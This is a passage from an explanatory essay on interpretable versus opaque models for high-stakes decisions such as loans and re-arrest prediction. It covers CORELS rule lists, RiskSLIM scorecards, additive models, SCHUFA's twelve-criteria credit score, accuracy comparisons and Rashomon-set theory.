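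Marques-Silva acknowledges that sufficient reasons can be too long to understand. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) develops one remedy, which is to require only a high probability that the output stays the same. That brings back the possibility of error that Rudin objects to, but the bank can at least state how likely an error is. The probability depends on the software's assumptions about how common different kinds of applicants are.

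A sufficient reason may also not tell an applicant everything she has to fix. "High debt" is a sufficient reason for rejecting the applicant who failed on two counts, but it leaves out the second count. She needs what logicians call a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. In her case that set contains both debt and length of residence.

### Do decision trees need explaining too?

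Researchers have used the same logic against models that people call interpretable. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) shows that a path through a tree can contain far more conditions than a sufficient reason for the prediction, and finds such redundancy in many published trees. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that decision trees should not serve as explanations and must themselves be explained.

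For example, a decision tree might first refuse applicants who have moved recently, then refuse any of the rest who have high debt. A long-term resident with high debt follows the path "has not moved recently, has high debt, refuse". If the bank copied this path into a letter, she might think that staying at one address had counted against her.

The objection is correct, but it gives the bank little reason to prefer an opaque model. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* accepts that a redundant path is still a correct explanation, and the 2022 work on trees includes algorithms that remove the redundancy in negligible time. For a random forest, the bank would need a solver to find any sufficient reason.

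Guaranteed reasons therefore show that explanations need not be wrong, but they do less to justify using opaque models in practice. They work best for groups of decision trees on tabular data, where Rudin thinks an opaque model is usually unnecessary. They also require access to the model's internals, so an outsider cannot use them to check a secret score such as COMPAS.

### Two proposals for regulators

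Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators ban the use of an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. Since she counts secret models as opaque, the ban would also cover a simple scorecard if its owner refused to publish it. A company that sold an opaque model despite an equally accurate interpretable alternative might be guilty of a kind of false advertising. Her weaker proposal would let organisations use opaque models but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the opacity, and developers would have to try interpretable methods.

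Both proposals depend on how organisations measure performance. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a curve for each input. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) A regulator would have to decide whether a gap of 0.017 exempts the opaque model from the ban. The researchers read their results as leaning against Rudin, because predictors built from the explanations also lost little accuracy. But that accuracy shows how well the explanations reproduce predictions, not whether they give the model's reasons.

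A company could also make an interpretable model look worse than it is. Rudin notes that machine-learning researchers have an incentive to tune rival methods poorly, and a company that sells an opaque model would have the same incentive. She expects the risk of public criticism to encourage more careful work, but that works only if others can test the company's claim.

The most obvious objection is that companies would lose their trade secrets. Rudin agrees that secrecy is profitable, and sees no way around this obstacle except policy. She reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences, and nobody could license such a simple model for much money. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public, and thinks academics and charitable foundations would be interested in such work. She admits that too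 broad a ban could discourage companies from developing useful models.

She accepts that cost because the company that profits from an opaque model often doesn't suffer when the model makes a mistake. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in his score while the company loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as good when several other models rated it dangerous, and outsiders could not find out why.

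Some people suggest that counterfactual explanations would help loan applicants while keeping the model secret. Rudin replies that the most useful counterfactual is the easiest for the applicant to achieve, and the bank doesn't know which one that is. One person may find it easier to save money than to get a better-paid job, while another may find the opposite, and either may discover that the change is harder than expected.

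Another objection is that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that a model people can game is probably badly designed, because anything that improves a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. Her answer holds only for inputs that affect the outcome. If a bank published that it favored applicants who listed a landline number, because they were less likely to default, more people would list one without becoming better borrowers. The bank could drop the input, but its predictions might then get slightly worse. Rudin says that models of re-arrest rely on correlations, not causes, so her answer does not resolve the objection for them.

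Interpretable models can also cost more to develop, because their designers need to know the subject well and finding the best model under strict limits on its form is a hard computational problem. Rudin replies that, for high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the time of analysts and computers. She concedes that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Her weaker proposal would expose this shortage too, because an organisation can't report the accuracy of methods its staff don't know how to use.

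### How the position has developed

The argument originally extended beyond tabular data. Rudin thought designers could build some forms of interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy. Rudin and Carlson (2019) claimed in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that an accurate, interpretable model is almost always available, and that this also holds for deep neural networks.

The claim about accuracy has since narrowed and gained a supporting theory. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems from problems without noise. In a noisy problem, cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two borrowers with the same file may behave differently, but identical photographs always show the same objects. She argues that noise leads to many models of about equal accuracy, some of them simple, so the trade-off between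 accuracy and interpretability disappears. Complicated neural networks dominate vision and language, which she considers free of noise, but she says they have made little difference to noisy problems.

The narrower claim still covers the main examples in this debate, loans and re-arrest, because both are noisy. It is less clear whether it covers medical images. A doctor reading a scan makes a high-stakes decision, but judging whether the scan shows a fracture seems closer to the chair example than to the loan example. Rudin still holds that opaque models are unsuitable for "really high stakes decisions", and an institution that followed her in such a case might have to give up accuracy.

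*Epistemic Compression* (2026) also makes a policy argument, saying that simple models are easier to adjust when conditions change and that opaque ones make it unclear who is accountable. It predicts that by 2031 regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration will move towards favouring models that are interpretable by design over post-hoc explanations, for systems that make high-stakes decisions autonomously. The predicted change is to guidance, rather than a ban of the kind Rudin proposed.

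Rudin has also moved away from looking for a single best model. For some datasets, her group can now list every good small decision tree, so that a doctor or loan officer can choose the one that makes the most sense. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Well-optimised decision trees and models that add up a curve for each input can meet this standard, and both can represent patterns that a straight-line formula can't.

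## What do inherently interpretable models look like?

Some models that fit on an index card are the result of a long computer search rather than an expert's judgement. One of them, built from records that ProPublica collected to study COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years.

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18 to 20 and male | New charge |
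| 2 | Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | New charge |
| 3 | Otherwise, more than three prior offences | New charge |
| 4 | Everyone else | No new charge |

The three-rule model above, which Rudin compares with COMPAS, is a rule list. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first condition that holds. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the program that produced the list, chose the conditions, their order and how many to include. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, 2017) describes the program.

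### A price on every rule

CORELS looks for the list d that minimises

R(d) = (share of training records that d gets wrong) + λK,

where K is the number of rules and λ is the price of each one. For the recidivism lists, the researchers mostly set λ to 0.005. An extra rule then has to lower the error rate by more than half a percentage point, which is about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. A higher price gives shorter lists.

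Older programs such as CART, from 1984, build decision trees greedily, picking the condition that looks best at each step without reconsidering earlier choices. Rudin says that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. When a greedy tree predicts badly, its designer can't tell whether the program missed a good small tree or none exists.

Trying every list would answer that question, but there are too many. CORELS had 122 candidate conditions for the recidivism data, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five.

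CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34 percent of people wrong, for a total of 0.355. The program then considers lists that begin with two other rules, which alone misclassify 34.7 percent of everyone in the data. Later rules can't correct these mistakes, because the first rule that applies to a person determines their prediction. Any list with this beginning therefore totals at least 0.347 + 0.010 = 0.357, which is worse than 0.355. The program can discard all of them, including about 1.7 million lists of three to five rules, after a single comparison.

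Other shortcuts narrow the search further. A rule that applies to fewer than 31 people can't reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. If two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so the program keeps only the more accurate order. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a realistic size without this step. If two people have identical records but different outcomes, every possible model gets one of them wrong, which sets a minimum error rate.

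The program stops once it has examined or eliminated every list, which proves that no list scores better than its final answer. It usually finds the best list within seconds and takes up to about ten minutes to complete the proof.

The proof covers only the training records and candidate conditions that the researchers supplied, so a person's prediction can change with different records. The list above predicts a new charge for a 23-year-old man with three prior offences. In their main tests, the researchers used slightly different age bands (21 to 22 and 23 to 25) and ran CORELS on ten overlapping samples of the data. Seven of the ten lists predict no new charge for him and three predict one, though each is provably the best for its sample. From any one list he can see exactly why he got his prediction, but not that a slightly different set of records would have reversed it.

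The researchers also let CORELS use race as a condition, and none of the optimal lists included it. They warn against basing policy on these lists because the lists are not causal models and R(d) gives wrongly flagging a defendant the same weight as wrongly clearing one.

### Scorecards with whole-number points

Scorecards are older than machine learning. In 1928 the criminologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners points for traits such as being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant, to predict whether they would violate parole. Doctors still use many scorecards that experts wrote. CHADS₂, a 2001 scorecard for stroke risk, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9 percent, and a total of 6 means a risk of 18.2 percent.

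Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a program called RiskSLIM that learns such cards from data. This card, which Rudin reproduces, predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 more |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
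| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose the 23-year-old is leaving prison with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance. He gets one point each for having at least two arrests, for the ordinance arrest and for his age. His total is 3, so his estimated risk is 88.1 percent. With the same record, his estimated risk would be 73.1 percent at 30 and 50 percent at 40.

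He can also work out which errors in his file would matter. If the ordinance arrest belongs to somebody else, deleting it removes one point and lowers his predicted risk to 73.1 percent. If one of the other two arrests is a mistake, deleting it doesn't change his score, because he would still have two arrests.

RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points b₁ to bₚ, for example between −10 and 10, that minimise

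(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of factors with non-zero points).

Here sᵢ is person i's total plus a constant, and yᵢ is 1 if the person was arrested and −1 if not. On the recidivism card the constant is −1, so the risk is 1/(1 + exp(1 − total)). The first term, the logistic loss, penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If the 23-year-old is arrested, he adds 0.13 to the sum, and if he isn't, he adds 2.13. CORELS counts every mistake the same. The logistic loss suits this card because the card is meant to give a percentage.

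These cards are hard to design because the points must be whole numbers. Ordinary logistic regression finds the best fractional coefficients quickly, and many designers then round them. But if five factors each have a coefficient of 0.4, all five round to zero, and someone with all of them loses 2 points. On the card above, that is the difference between 73 and 27 percent. Checking every combination of whole numbers is also impractical, since ten factors with points from −5 to 5 give about 26 billion possible cards. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before the team used RiskSLIM.

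Ustun and Rudin's method depends on the logistic loss being shaped like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else. The program replaces the bowl with a few such planes, finds the best card for this approximation, adds a new plane at that card, and repeats. The approximation never overestimates the loss, so its minimum is a lower limit on the loss of any card. The search ends when the loss of the best card found so far reaches that limit. The program uses the data only to calculate each plane, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of people.

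The standard form of the method stalls because each round must fully solve a whole-number problem, and these problems get harder every round. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 factors, it got stuck at round 86 and still had a poor card after six hours. RiskSLIM instead runs a single search. It splits the possible cards into regions, ignores the whole-number requirement inside each region, and adds a plane only when the solution consists of whole numbers. On the same dataset, it found a card within 10 percent of the best possible score in 9 minutes and the best card in just under four hours.

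Designers can add requirements, such as a maximum of five factors or a limit on how much the card's predictions may differ between two groups. If the best card that meets them predicts badly, the proof shows that the requirements are too strict. A doctor who built the card by hand couldn't know whether the requirements were too strict or they had missed a better card.

### Additive models and the asthma error

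A scorecard gives the same point for any age between 18 and 24, then drops it. A generalised additive model replaces each row of points with a curve:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M).

The user reads one height off each curve and adds the heights to get a prediction. The curves can have any shape, so risk could stay flat until 60 and then rise steeply. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

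The classic way to fit the curves is to minimise

logistic loss + Σ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(t)² dt,

where the integral measures how sharply curve j bends. A straight line costs nothing, and a jagged curve has to earn its bends by predicting better. Explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft researchers developed, control the curves differently. They build tiny decision trees, each of which may use only one input, and go round the inputs thousands of times. Each tree corrects a small part of the remaining error, and training stops when predictions on separate data no longer improve. Adding up all the trees for one input gives a single stepped curve that anyone can plot.

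These machines can also include a few tables for pairs of inputs that act together. Choosing the pairs is the hard part, since 46 inputs have 1,035 pairs. The program estimates which pairs would reduce the remaining error most, to avoid refitting the model for each one.

The best-known use of such a model is predicting which pneumonia patients will die. In 2015 Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues trained one with 46 inputs on the records of 14,199 patients, to help hospitals decide who could safely recover at home. In the model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying.

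The pattern in the data was real. The hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home without the treatment that had kept their risk low. In the 1990s, researchers had found the asthma pattern in the same data with a separate rule-learning program. Their neural network was the most accurate model they had, but they decided not to use it on patients, partly because it might contain similar errors that nobody had found.

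In the additive model, asthma has its own term, so doctors can change it without touching the others. They can set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. With invented numbers, for a patient of 75 with a worrying blood test:

| Term | As trained | Asthma set to zero | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Age 75 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Blood test | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
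| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Total | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| Risk of death | 15% | 21% | 27% |

Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less safe. Patients with asthma often wheeze, so some of the benefit of intensive care could appear in the new model as an effect of wheezing, where doctors would be less likely to spot it.

Testing on past patients would not have exposed the error. Patients with asthma did survive more often in the old records, so the edited model would probably look slightly less accurate than the dangerous one. To catch the error, someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to read the model. The additive form made that possible, but doctors would still miss a misleading curve that didn't surprise them.

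Additive models are also used to predict loan defaults. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition in 2018 in which entrants had to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, now uses a points score of this kind for most of the country's adults. It holds data on about 68 million people, and banks, phone companies and online shops consult it before they sign contracts. On 17 March 2026 it replaced a system that drew on roughly 250 data attributes with a score of twelve criteria, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA publishes the criteria, adds up the points for each, and gives a total between 100 and 999. Consumers and companies now see the same number, which they did not before. Four of the criteria work like this:

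| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, just after settling one | 264, with none on file |
| Enquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, under six months | 81, from 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0, under three months | 69, from 20 years |

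Together these are worth up to 531 points, which leaves 468 for the other eight. Expatica reports that those eight include time at the current address and instalment loans taken out in the past year. SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unsettled default.

A consumer can work out the effect of a default by hand. Someone with full points on everything else would have 835 points just after settling a default, 870 a year later and 887 after two years, compared with 999 with no default. The bottom of the scale also makes sense, since someone who has just settled a default and earns no points on any other criterion would have 100.

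SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), is more critical. It analyses complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. These are individual cases, chosen because they stood out, so they can't show how common a problem is.

Some people complained that their rating fell when SCHUFA switched to the new formula, although their finances had not changed. One man could not tell which factors had moved him from "excellent" to "acceptable". The new points alone don't show this, because a comparison also needs the old formula, which SCHUFA kept secret. Others asked SCHUFA about their own case and got only general information.

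Many of the complaints are about the criteria. One consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another had more than €300,000 available and no debts but scored only 695. People who switch banks to save fees objected to losing points for it. These consumers understood at least part of the model and thought it was unreasonable. Letting people make such judgments is arguably a benefit of publishing it.

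Because the criteria are published, people can also check them for stand-ins for excluded traits such as age, a concern shared with the COMPAS dispute. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not count (Biallo, 2026). But if people normally get their first credit card or overdraft at 18, nobody under 33 can earn all 81 points for the age of their oldest credit card, and nobody under 38 can earn all 69 for the age of their oldest bank contract. A 22-year-old in vzbv's report complained that SCHUFA treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as risks. The criteria could still be justified, since long relationships with a bank may well predict repayment.

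Consumers can check the addition in a minute, but nobody can tell from the points alone whether they predict default. That takes the repayment records of many borrowers, which consumers don't have. vzbv's report has no accuracy figures either, and it lists the validity of the data and models among the questions that lawmakers still have to settle.

The accuracy of a readable score also depends on the data used to calculate it. One man told his advice centre that SCHUFA had recorded the wrong length of residence for him. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of registration, and it did not tell him where the entry came from.

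### Interpretable in name only

A model from one of these families can still be hard to read. A balanced decision tree with 512 leaves needs only nine conditions to reach any prediction, so a loan applicant could follow her own path, but an auditor would have to read all 512 paths to know how the bank treats everyone. Long rule lists are worse, because the 150th rule applies only to people whom the first 149 missed, and nobody can interpret it without them. In additive models with dozens of curves, two inputs that nearly always rise together can get one curve that is too high and another that is too low, so both plots mislead even if their sum is accurate.

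A short model can also be unreadable if its inputs are. A five-row scorecard might give 2 points for "third principal component above 0.7". A principal component is a weighted mixture of many inputs, so that row contains a second model. A bank's scorecard has the same problem if one row uses the applicant's credit score. Before March 2026, a row for a SCHUFA score would have added roughly 250 undisclosed attributes to a scorecard that looked simple.

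A reader can see exactly what a short rule list does with a familiar input and still not know why the pattern exists, as with asthma. Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS on records of New York police stops to predict whether a search would find a weapon. One list predicts a weapon if the stop took place on transit authority property, or if the officer's reason was a suspicious bulge or a suspicious object. The link between a bulge and a weapon is obvious, but the list doesn't explain why the location matters. The cause might be who carries weapons on the subway, or how officers there decide whom to search.

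## Do interpretable models predict less accurately on tabular data?

Rudin argues that for most tabular data with noisy outcomes, interpretable models such as scorecards and additive models predict about as accurately as opaque ones. She and her co-authors support this with results on re-arrest and loans, and with a mathematical argument for why similar results should hold elsewhere.

### Re-arrest in Broward County

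According to Rudin, the three-rule CORELS list wrongly flags and wrongly clears defendants in the Broward County data at rates similar to COMPAS's. Those rates are high. If a medium or high score counts as a prediction of re-arrest, ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS was correct for roughly 64 percent of black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants. Predicting no re-arrest for everyone would have been correct for half of the black defendants and six in ten of the white defendants.

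Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used even less information. Their logistic regression had only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. Its predictions were correct for 67 percent of the county's defendants, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better than COMPAS.

These results reflect badly on COMPAS, but they are weaker evidence about opaque models in general. Experts designed COMPAS around a survey, without a machine-learning algorithm, and it is opaque because it is secret. Outperforming it therefore doesn't show that a simple model can match a complicated one fitted to the same records. The competing models also had an advantage because researchers trained them on defendants from Broward County, where the comparison was made. Two other studies that Rudin cites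 are more relevant because they compared standard machine-learning methods with interpretable ones for predicting re-arrest. She reports that the two kinds were about equally accurate for many definitions of re-arrest and many types of crime.

### The FICO challenge

The loan data from FICO's 2018 competition allow a more direct test. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed. The data have 23 inputs describing applicants' credit histories, and the task is to predict default. Rudin and her co-authors report these averages over ten test sets:

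| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The interpretable additive model came first. It groups related inputs, such as those about late payments, into a few small scores and then combines the scores. Two even simpler models came close. A decision tree with seven leaves and an additive model with eleven inputs and no interactions between them were each right about 72 percent of the time.

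Each accuracy has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the table shows no detectable difference between the additive model and boosted trees. The researchers developed the winning model themselves, so Rudin's warning that researchers tune rival methods poorly applies here too. FICO had already turned the raw records into meaningful inputs, and it seems to have chosen a high-risk group in which about half the applicants defaulted. Rudin and colleagues say that very similar results hold for many other datasets, but one competition cannot establish that.

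### Comparisons across many datasets

The claim that simple models can predict well on tabular data is older than this debate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, traces it to a 1993 study by Robert Holte, who found that very simple rules did surprisingly well on such data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), which comes from outside Rudin's group, cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complicated ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

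A simple model with 90 percent of a complicated model's predictive power can still be noticeably less accurate. Suppose half of all applicants default and the complicated model classifies 74 percent of applicants correctly, 24 points better than guessing. If predictive power means this improvement, the simple model gains 21.6 points over guessing and classifies 71.6 percent correctly.

More recent work has tested better interpretable models. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls their comparison strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. It adds that broad comparisons often leave out the strongest interpretable methods, including explainable boosting machines and programs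 that search for the best small decision tree.

That omission matters because weak interpretable models do lose accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop the CART decision tree program, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin accepts the B for CART, but objects that he judged all decision trees by one program from 1984. She also concedes that straight-line models are often too simple.

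The opaque models have improved as well. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks that developers train in advance on many other tables. Such a network can then make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. Three recent comparisons put them ahead of boosted trees:

- The developers of a software library for these models report in *TabTune* (2025) that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, with averages of about 85 to 88 percent against 83 to 86 percent.
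- In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828. The gap was 0.026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.047.
- *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 14 datasets about loan default. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of them.

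If the two programs in the credit comparison were equally likely to win on each dataset, and the results were independent, the chance of one particular program winning on at least 13 of the 14 would be less than one in a thousand. A consistent advantage can still be small, but the result casts some doubt on Rudin's claim that complicated neural networks make little difference on noisy problems such as predicting loan default.

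An interpretable model that only matches boosted trees would probably be about two points less accurate than a foundation model on datasets like these. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different collections of data. A bank could measure the gap by running both kinds of model on its own loans.

The accuracy gap should depend on the data. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says that complicated models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complicated and there are enough records, spread widely over the possible input values. Rudin and colleagues similarly expect few good models, and perhaps no simple one, when a complicated rule determines the outcomes without noise.

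An opaque model is a rule of that kind, because it always gives the same output for the same file. Rudin and colleagues conclude that imitating a chosen opaque model with a simple one will usually reduce accuracy, even when predicting the real outcome with a simple one does not. A bank might find a seven-leaf tree that predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, even if no tree of that size reproduces the network's decisions. This is a strong reason to train a simple model on the repayment records instead of the opaque model's outputs.

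### What a small gap costs

A difference in accuracy that looks negligible in a table of results can matter a good deal to a large lender and its customers. If a bank uses a model that is two percentage points less accurate, it will make about 200 more wrong decisions in every 10,000, or 20,000 more in a million. Some applicants will miss out on loans they would have repaid, and others will receive loans they can't afford.

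A gap in AUC is harder to convert into mistakes. For every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, a model with an AUC 0.017 lower puts about 17 more pairs in the wrong order. A wrongly ordered pair affects the bank's decisions only if the bank's pass mark falls between the two scores. The gap between the models may be larger or smaller near the pass mark than elsewhere, so the bank should compare them there.

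Small gaps are also hard to measure. If a model is right about 72 percent of applicants, its measured accuracy on a test of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point gap between models could easily be chance. With 100,000 applicants, the standard error is about 0.14 points. Testing both models on the same applicants usually makes the comparison more precise. Still, a study that finds no significant difference on a small dataset has not ruled out a difference that would affect thousands of people.

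A model can be less accurate in use than in tests on old records. Typing errors in a long questionnaire, or a misleading pattern like the asthma one, can lower accuracy by more than two points without showing up in a test. Rudin and colleagues recommend first measuring how accurate opaque models are, then trying to match them with modern interpretable methods. *General Pitfalls* advises starting with simple models and measuring how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds. Either procedure would give the bank an accuracy difference to weigh against the benefits of a readable model.

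### Why noisy data might allow a simple model

Rudin's mathematical argument concerns the Rashomon set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as every model f in a class that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ,

where L is the average loss on the training records, f\* is the best model in the class, and θ is the extra loss that someone is willing to accept. If the loss is the error rate, θ = 0.01 admits every model within one percentage point of the best.

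Each possible model can be treated as a point in a space where models with similar outputs are close together. The Rashomon set, which contains the good models, is a region of this space. Suppose that every complicated model in the region has a simple model within a distance δ. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the region, the simple model nearest to the ball's centre is also in the region, so it is a good model too. If four separate balls fit, there are at least four good simple models.

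The proof assumes that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its loss, and that the simple models lie within a distance δ of the complicated ones. The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change, the best complicated model has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most Kδ higher, even if there are few other good models. The important question is therefore how small δ can be for models that fit on an index card.

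According to one approximation result that Semenova and colleagues list, if a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, a function that takes only N different values can come within 1/(2N) of it everywhere. Seven values are enough to come within about 0.07, and fifty are enough to come within 0.01. But each value may have to apply to a region of any shape, whereas each split in an ordinary decision tree uses only one input. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are not simple to verify in practice.

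They also consider an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If 1 percent of all models are good, 500 randomly chosen ones will include at least one good model about 99 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent are good, the chance falls to 39 percent. The size of the Rashomon set matters a great deal in this case, but in practice simple models such as scorecards are not a random sample of a larger class such as neural networks.

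Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why noisy data might produce large Rashomon sets. Take a model that is wrong about 10 percent of people, then reverse the recorded outcome of one person in five at random. The model is now wrong about 26 percent. The variance of its loss, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. For the good models in a class, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the error on new cases exceeds the error on the training records by no more than

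(2/3n) · log(|R|/ε) + √((2σ²/n) · log(|R|/ε)),

where n is the number of records, |R| is the number of good models and σ² is the largest variance among them. More noise raises σ² and therefore the limit. An analyst who notices that complicated models do much worse on new cases will switch to simpler ones. The rest of the argument holds that good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, and that some of them are likely to be simpler still.

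| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise increases the variance of the loss | Theorems for randomly reversed outcomes and some other kinds of noise |
| Higher variance makes models do worse on new cases | A theorem about the largest likely shortfall, not the actual one |
| Analysts respond by choosing simpler models | An assumption about good practice; in tests on four datasets, the best depth for a tree fell as noise increased |
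| Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class | A theorem for decision trees under two assumptions, and measurements on 19 datasets |
| A large set of good models contains a simple one | A theorem that assumes simple models lie close to complicated ones |

Semenova and her co-authors say that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. The fourth step also has a limitation, because each class has its own best model. A class of very small trees could contain many models nearly as good as its best one, while all of them predict worse than a neural network. Only a test on new cases can rule that out.

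The formula also suggests that the argument should weaken as the number of records grows. Its main term depends on the variance divided by the number of records, so a lender can offset a doubling of the variance by collecting about twice as many records. A large bank may therefore have enough data to learn a complicated pattern, if one exists, despite the noise. Foundation models may also avoid the problem, because they use what they learned from other tables as well as the bank's own records. That might explain their advantage on the default datasets, although the credit comparison doesn't test it.

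### Good models that disagree about a person

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that having many good models has a drawback. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still decide the same person's case differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If two models each make the wrong yes-or-no prediction for 28 percent of applicants, they can disagree about anywhere from none of the applicants to 56 percent, depending on how much their errors overlap. If each is wrong about only 2 percent, they can disagree about at most 4 percent. The noise that helps simple models compete therefore also leaves more room for arbitrary decisions.

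Semenova, Chen and colleagues measure the disagreement by counting each distinct pattern of predictions once and calculating

(2/n) · Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of patterns that are right about person i. The same arithmetic applies to the 23-year-old man with three prior offences, for whom seven CORELS lists predicted no new charge and three predicted one. If two courts each picked one of the ten lists at random, they would disagree about him 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. When the researchers added noise to 12 datasets, both the number of good trees and the disagreement between them tended to rise.

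Accurate models can also reach the same decision by relying on different inputs. In the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and recorded how much each model's loss increased. Scrambling an input called ExternalRiskEstimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 percent and the two-layer additive model's by only 1 percent. Scrambling the applicant's use of revolving credit raised logistic regression's loss by 23 percent and barely changed the additive model's loss. Two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same woman and send her different principal reasons, each faithful to the model that produced the decision.

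Rudin regards the variety of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose, for example, the one that treats groups most equally. For the COMPAS data, software lets users browse the 1,365 best small trees. Opaque models vary in the same way, but the problem is harder to see. Rudin and colleagues cite a study of medical images, health records and language models in which changing only the random starting point of training could dramatically alter a model's behaviour.

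Researchers have also proposed calculating the highest and lowest predictions that any good model would give a person. A bank could use this range to identify applicants whom some good models would accept and others would refuse, and refer them to a loan officer for review. Without such a check, a lender with 1,365 acceptable trees has considerable discretion over who gets a loan, even if every applicant can read the tree it chooses.

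## Does the argument hold for images, text and language models?

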